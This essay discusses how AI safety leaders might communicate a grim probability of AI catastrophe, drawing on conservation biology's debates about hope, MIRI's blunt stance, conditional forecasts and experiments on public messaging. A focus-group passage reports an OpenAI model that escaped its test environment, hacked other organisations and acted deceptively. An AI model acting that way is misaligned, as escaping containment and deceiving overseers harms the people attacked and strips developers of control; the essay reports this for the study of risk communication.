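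### Promoting hope

Conservationists have argued about hope for years. In *The Culture of Conservation Biologists*, Swaisgood and Sheppard (2010) complained of a lasting culture of hopelessness in their field. They feared it would affect recruitment and make the public harder to mobilise, because people must believe their actions make a difference. They wanted professional rituals in which conservationists would regularly confront their despair and look for good news. In Mongabay's *Why conservationists need a little hope* (2014), Sheppard suggested that conferences hold sessions on success stories and that journals require authors to explain how their work could help the species they study. One forum writer similarly advises discouraged AI safety researchers to spend one to three minutes a day imagining how their plan could succeed.

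Their best argument is about recruitment. Swaisgood asked readers to picture a hard-working student who wants to make a difference, surrounded by professionals who constantly say that nothing can be done. She may fight cancer instead, and conservation would lose someone who might have produced one of its successes. Sheppard added that a gloomy field will attract pessimists, who will make it gloomier. There is little sign of that so far, since British conservationists scored somewhat higher on general optimism than other people, although a survey of conservationists excludes students who never joined the field.

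In *Conservation science must engender hope to succeed*, Garnett and Lindenmayer (2011) made the more practical argument that relentless warnings of mass extinction were having too little effect on politicians and the public, and might eventually backfire. That doesn't show that hopeful messages would work better. According to *Neither hope nor fear*, most conservationists favoured optimistic messages by 2019, but there was little evidence that such messages changed anyone's behaviour.

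The idea has nevertheless grown into organised movements. One is Conservation Optimism, which Dean and Wilson describe as an attempt to prevent despair among people who work in conservation. The leaders of another, Earth Optimism, have argued that hopelessness could itself become "a driver of extinction".

The facts may not justify much hope. The biologist William Lidicker supported Swaisgood and Sheppard, but his letter *Hope and Realism in Conservation Biology* (2011) lists 10 reasons for hope and 20 for despair. Swaisgood and Sheppard conceded that there was "more empirical reason for pessimism than hope". According to ESA's *Emerging Issues Symposium II* (2012), they had called hope "the necessary alternative" rather than the logical one. This position is awkward for scientists, because staff who learn that their leaders recommend hope for its usefulness have a reason to discount the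 next piece of good news.

Hope may also make people passive. According to an essay by the ecologist Andrew Park in Common Dreams, the environmental writer Derrick Jensen thinks people can start working honestly on a problem only after they stop hoping that it will somehow not get worse. *Understanding hope and what it means for the future of conservation* (Park, Williams and Zurba, 2020) distinguishes passive hope, which is wanting a good outcome but doing nothing to bring it about, from active hope, which requires a possible goal and a way to pursue it. Park thinks active hope helps conservationists persist, but he admits that acting may sometimes produce hope.

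Active hope requires only a plan that might work, not good odds. Jensen's objection doesn't apply to this kind of hope, which also gives leaders no reason to make the field's prospects sound better than they are. Swaisgood took a similar view. He told Mongabay that the goal was to convince people that nature would do better if they acted, not that it was doing well.

### Stating the odds bluntly

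MIRI staff think people should report what they believe, however bleak it is. When critics warned that MIRI could lose its influence this way, staff replied that others should judge them on their predictions and trust them less if those predictions failed. They also thought that if they campaigned on more palatable grounds than the difficulty of alignment, they would have no good answer when a company announced an apparent breakthrough. By giving their real reason, they can dispute false claims of progress and admit that genuine progress would weaken their case.

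It is hard to judge a forecaster by her estimate of a 25% chance of extinction. Survival would not refute the forecast, which implies that survival is more likely, and after an extinction nobody would be left to assess it. A forecaster who wants to be held accountable also has to make predictions that others can check sooner, such as whether a particular safety method will still work on next year's models.

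A bare number can also mean different things to different people. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety saying before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The outsiders' reading may be reasonable, because even a very uncertain 10% is far more risk than people accept from an aeroplane. Many people took Hubinger's estimate for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering, so a blunt estimate may not be believed, especially when it comes from someone whose employer sells the product.

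The more serious worry is about newcomers. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy feared that an atmosphere of hopelessness would discourage people from trying original approaches to alignment, which is the work most likely to prove MIRI wrong. The effect of stating terrible odds depends largely on the reasons given for them. Soares once wrote that alignment is probably about as hard as other sciences that humanity has mastered, and that he was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hardest parts. A student who hears only the odds may choose another career without learning that those parts need more researchers.

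Someone who hears a very bleak estimate might also think it justifies a desperate scheme. Anyone who announces such an estimate can warn against desperate schemes at the same time, as Yudkowsky did in "Death with Dignity".

### Directing attention to what people can still change

Leaders could instead state the odds once, then talk mostly about what their listeners can influence. Research on health messages supports this. *Beyond “AI Can Make Mistakes”* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages generally worked, but worked better when they also told people how to respond. The approach also fits the survey of conservationists, in which satisfaction with one's own contribution was more closely linked to low distress than optimism about nature was. However, one person can't make AI safe in the way that a smoker can respond to a health warning by quitting.

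Climate scientists can easily describe their prospects in terms of partial progress because every tenth of a degree matters, but extinction either happens or it doesn't. A milestone such as a reliable test for one kind of deception by AI systems helps prevent extinction only if it makes eventual success more likely. Leaders who celebrate milestones without checking this may give their staff a sense of progress when the odds of survival haven't changed.

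Some AI risks come in degrees, though. An AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people is far less bad than one that kills a million, so even imperfect defences are worth having. Inequality and the loss of political power can also be more or less severe. Delaying a catastrophe also has value. If one that would kill everyone came five years later, about eight billion people would get up to five more years of life, and researchers would have five more years to prevent it.

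The probability of extinction can fall by small amounts, so even someone who cares only about survival can value partial progress. But lowering it by one percentage point is less satisfying than preventing a tenth of a degree of warming, because climate scientists can measure temperature, while nobody can observe a change in the probability of extinction. A team leader who claims that a milestone improved the odds should therefore explain how, and let her colleagues challenge the explanation.

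### Ranges and conditional plans

A single p(doom) figure doesn't show how much people disagree or which choices could change the outcome. Reporting the leaders' survey as "25%" leaves out that half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he made a conditional forecast instead. Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", and he said most people could die as a result. He warned of the danger without predicting whether anyone would build such a system.

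The team leader could split up her 25% in a similar way. Suppose she thinks governments are equally likely to restrain AI development or leave it alone, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% if they restrain it and 45% if they don't:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%

If a campaign raised the chance of restraint from 50% to 60%, overall risk would fall to 21%. If technical research instead reduced the risk in the case without restraint from 45% to 35%, overall risk would fall to 20%. Her listeners can see what each kind of work might achieve, and anyone who disagrees can say which number seems wrong. She can also commit to a plan for each case, as Anthropic did with its three scenarios for how hard safety might be.

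The extra detail has drawbacks. A company could quote only the bottom of a range, and a campaigner only the top. A range is also ambiguous, since it might describe disagreement among experts or one person's uncertainty. Conditional forecasts are hard to check if the condition never arises. And if the original 25% was a guess based on intuition, splitting it into three more guesses may make it look more scientific without making it more accurate.

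### One estimate stated four ways

The team leader's original statement might be, "I think there is a 25% chance that AI causes a catastrophe." Here is how she could rewrite it under each proposal.

| Proposal | Statement |
|---|---|
| Promote hope | "There is a 75% chance that we avoid a catastrophe, and people who join us now can improve it." |
| State the odds bluntly | "There is a 25% chance that AI kills us all or permanently takes away our control of the future. Nobody yet knows how to prevent that." |
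| Direct attention to what can change | "I put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%. This year we are building tests for deceptive models. If developers use them, I think they could bring it down to 24%." |
| Give a range and a plan | "My best guess is 25%, but many experts say anything from 14% to 50%. I'd say 45% if development continues unchecked and 5% if governments restrain it. If next year's models fail our safety tests, we will call for a halt." |

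The first version uses the same estimate but may sound safer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that patients are more likely to accept a drug when told it has a 90% chance of causing no side effects. It recommends stating the chance of harm instead, because the positive version may encourage people to take risks. This is good advice when addressing a legislator or an executive who is deciding how much risk to allow. It matters less for a discouraged researcher who already works on reducing the risk and may find the 75% easier to live with.

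The second version could have the opposite effects. "Nobody yet knows how to prevent that" gives a legislator a strong reason to slow development, but a student might take it to mean that nobody can prevent it.

### Experiments on messages about AI risk

Recent experiments have mostly tested messages on the public. None compared these four approaches, but several tested some part of them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The three experiments, run in 2024, divided 10,800 people in the United States and Britain into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short summaries, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. In the two experiments that measured it, the existential-risk headlines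 raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect on a ten-point scale was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test a common objection to blunt warnings, that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence of this. In one experiment, headlines about existential risk seemed to make immediate harms look slightly less serious, but this did not happen in the next experiment. People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

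A message can change people's beliefs without leading them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked only fourth.

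These rankings only compare the messages with each other, so they don't show whether any of them motivates people. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist greatly reduced the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that most people avoid reminders of death, and that AI safety researchers are unusual in responding to them with action. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, researchers may be bad at guessing what will attract other people to the field.

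Events in 2026 may have changed how people react to warnings about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the consultancy held in July and August. In the first round, warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, the script replaced those warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified and no longer found catastrophe implausible.

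The consultancy changed other parts of the script between the rounds and doesn't report how many people took part, so the incident may not fully explain the difference in results. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for testing and incident reporting without persuading anyone to accept a high p(doom).

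*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the March 2026 survey at Harvard, which tested a longer and blunter message. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physics teacher Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered questionnaires both before and after the event. Respondents chose from ranges and were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%.

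| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. However, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The fall among experts reflects only two people. The results show that a blunt talk can persuade newcomers, but Kestin and Soares did not ask whether attendees felt more or less inclined to act on the risk.

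Specialists seem harder to persuade. Field randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. None clearly changed the experts' views. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Readers rated Russell's explanation of alignment more favourably than the others, including Aschenbrenner's more emotional scenario.

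### What staff, recruits and policymakers need

Staff who already work on AI safety have usually heard bleak estimates many times. They need honest odds to choose between research agendas, and they would probably notice if a leader sounded more hopeful than her evidence allowed. She could help them more by explaining why she holds her estimate and how their projects might improve the odds. She should also say that the estimate is her own and that many of her colleagues would give a different one.

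Discouragement may harm the field more when it affects recruits, who can choose another career before they have contributed anything. But hiding the odds from them would only delay the problem, because they would learn them from their new colleagues and might then leave. Recruits need to know what one more person could do, and both a hopeful slogan and a bare probability leave that out. The third version of the team leader's statement includes it, provided she can defend the claim that her tests would reduce the risk.

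Policymakers and the public have a different decision to make, about how much risk to allow, and they may not need a probability to make it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits expert warnings with prompting rapid political action in 2023. That year, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, a one-sentence statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and 28 countries then signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Neither the call for a pause nor the one-sentence statement depended on a probability. AI systems were also improving quickly that year, so governments might have acted without the warnings. The public was much less interested. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low.

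MIRI staff have suggested another reason not to rely on a number. A policymaker can fairly easily confirm that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that many leaders in the field fear they will run out of time. She would find it much harder to confirm that a solution is decades away, or that the chance of catastrophe is 25% rather than 5%.

The team leader cannot count on one audience not hearing what she tells another. Hubinger used the sort of probability that AI researchers routinely discuss, and it soon reached lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. The leader can emphasise the 75% to her staff and the 25% to a legislator, because both describe the same estimate. If she gave recruits a lower figure than she gave the legislator, both would have good reason to distrust her once they found out.
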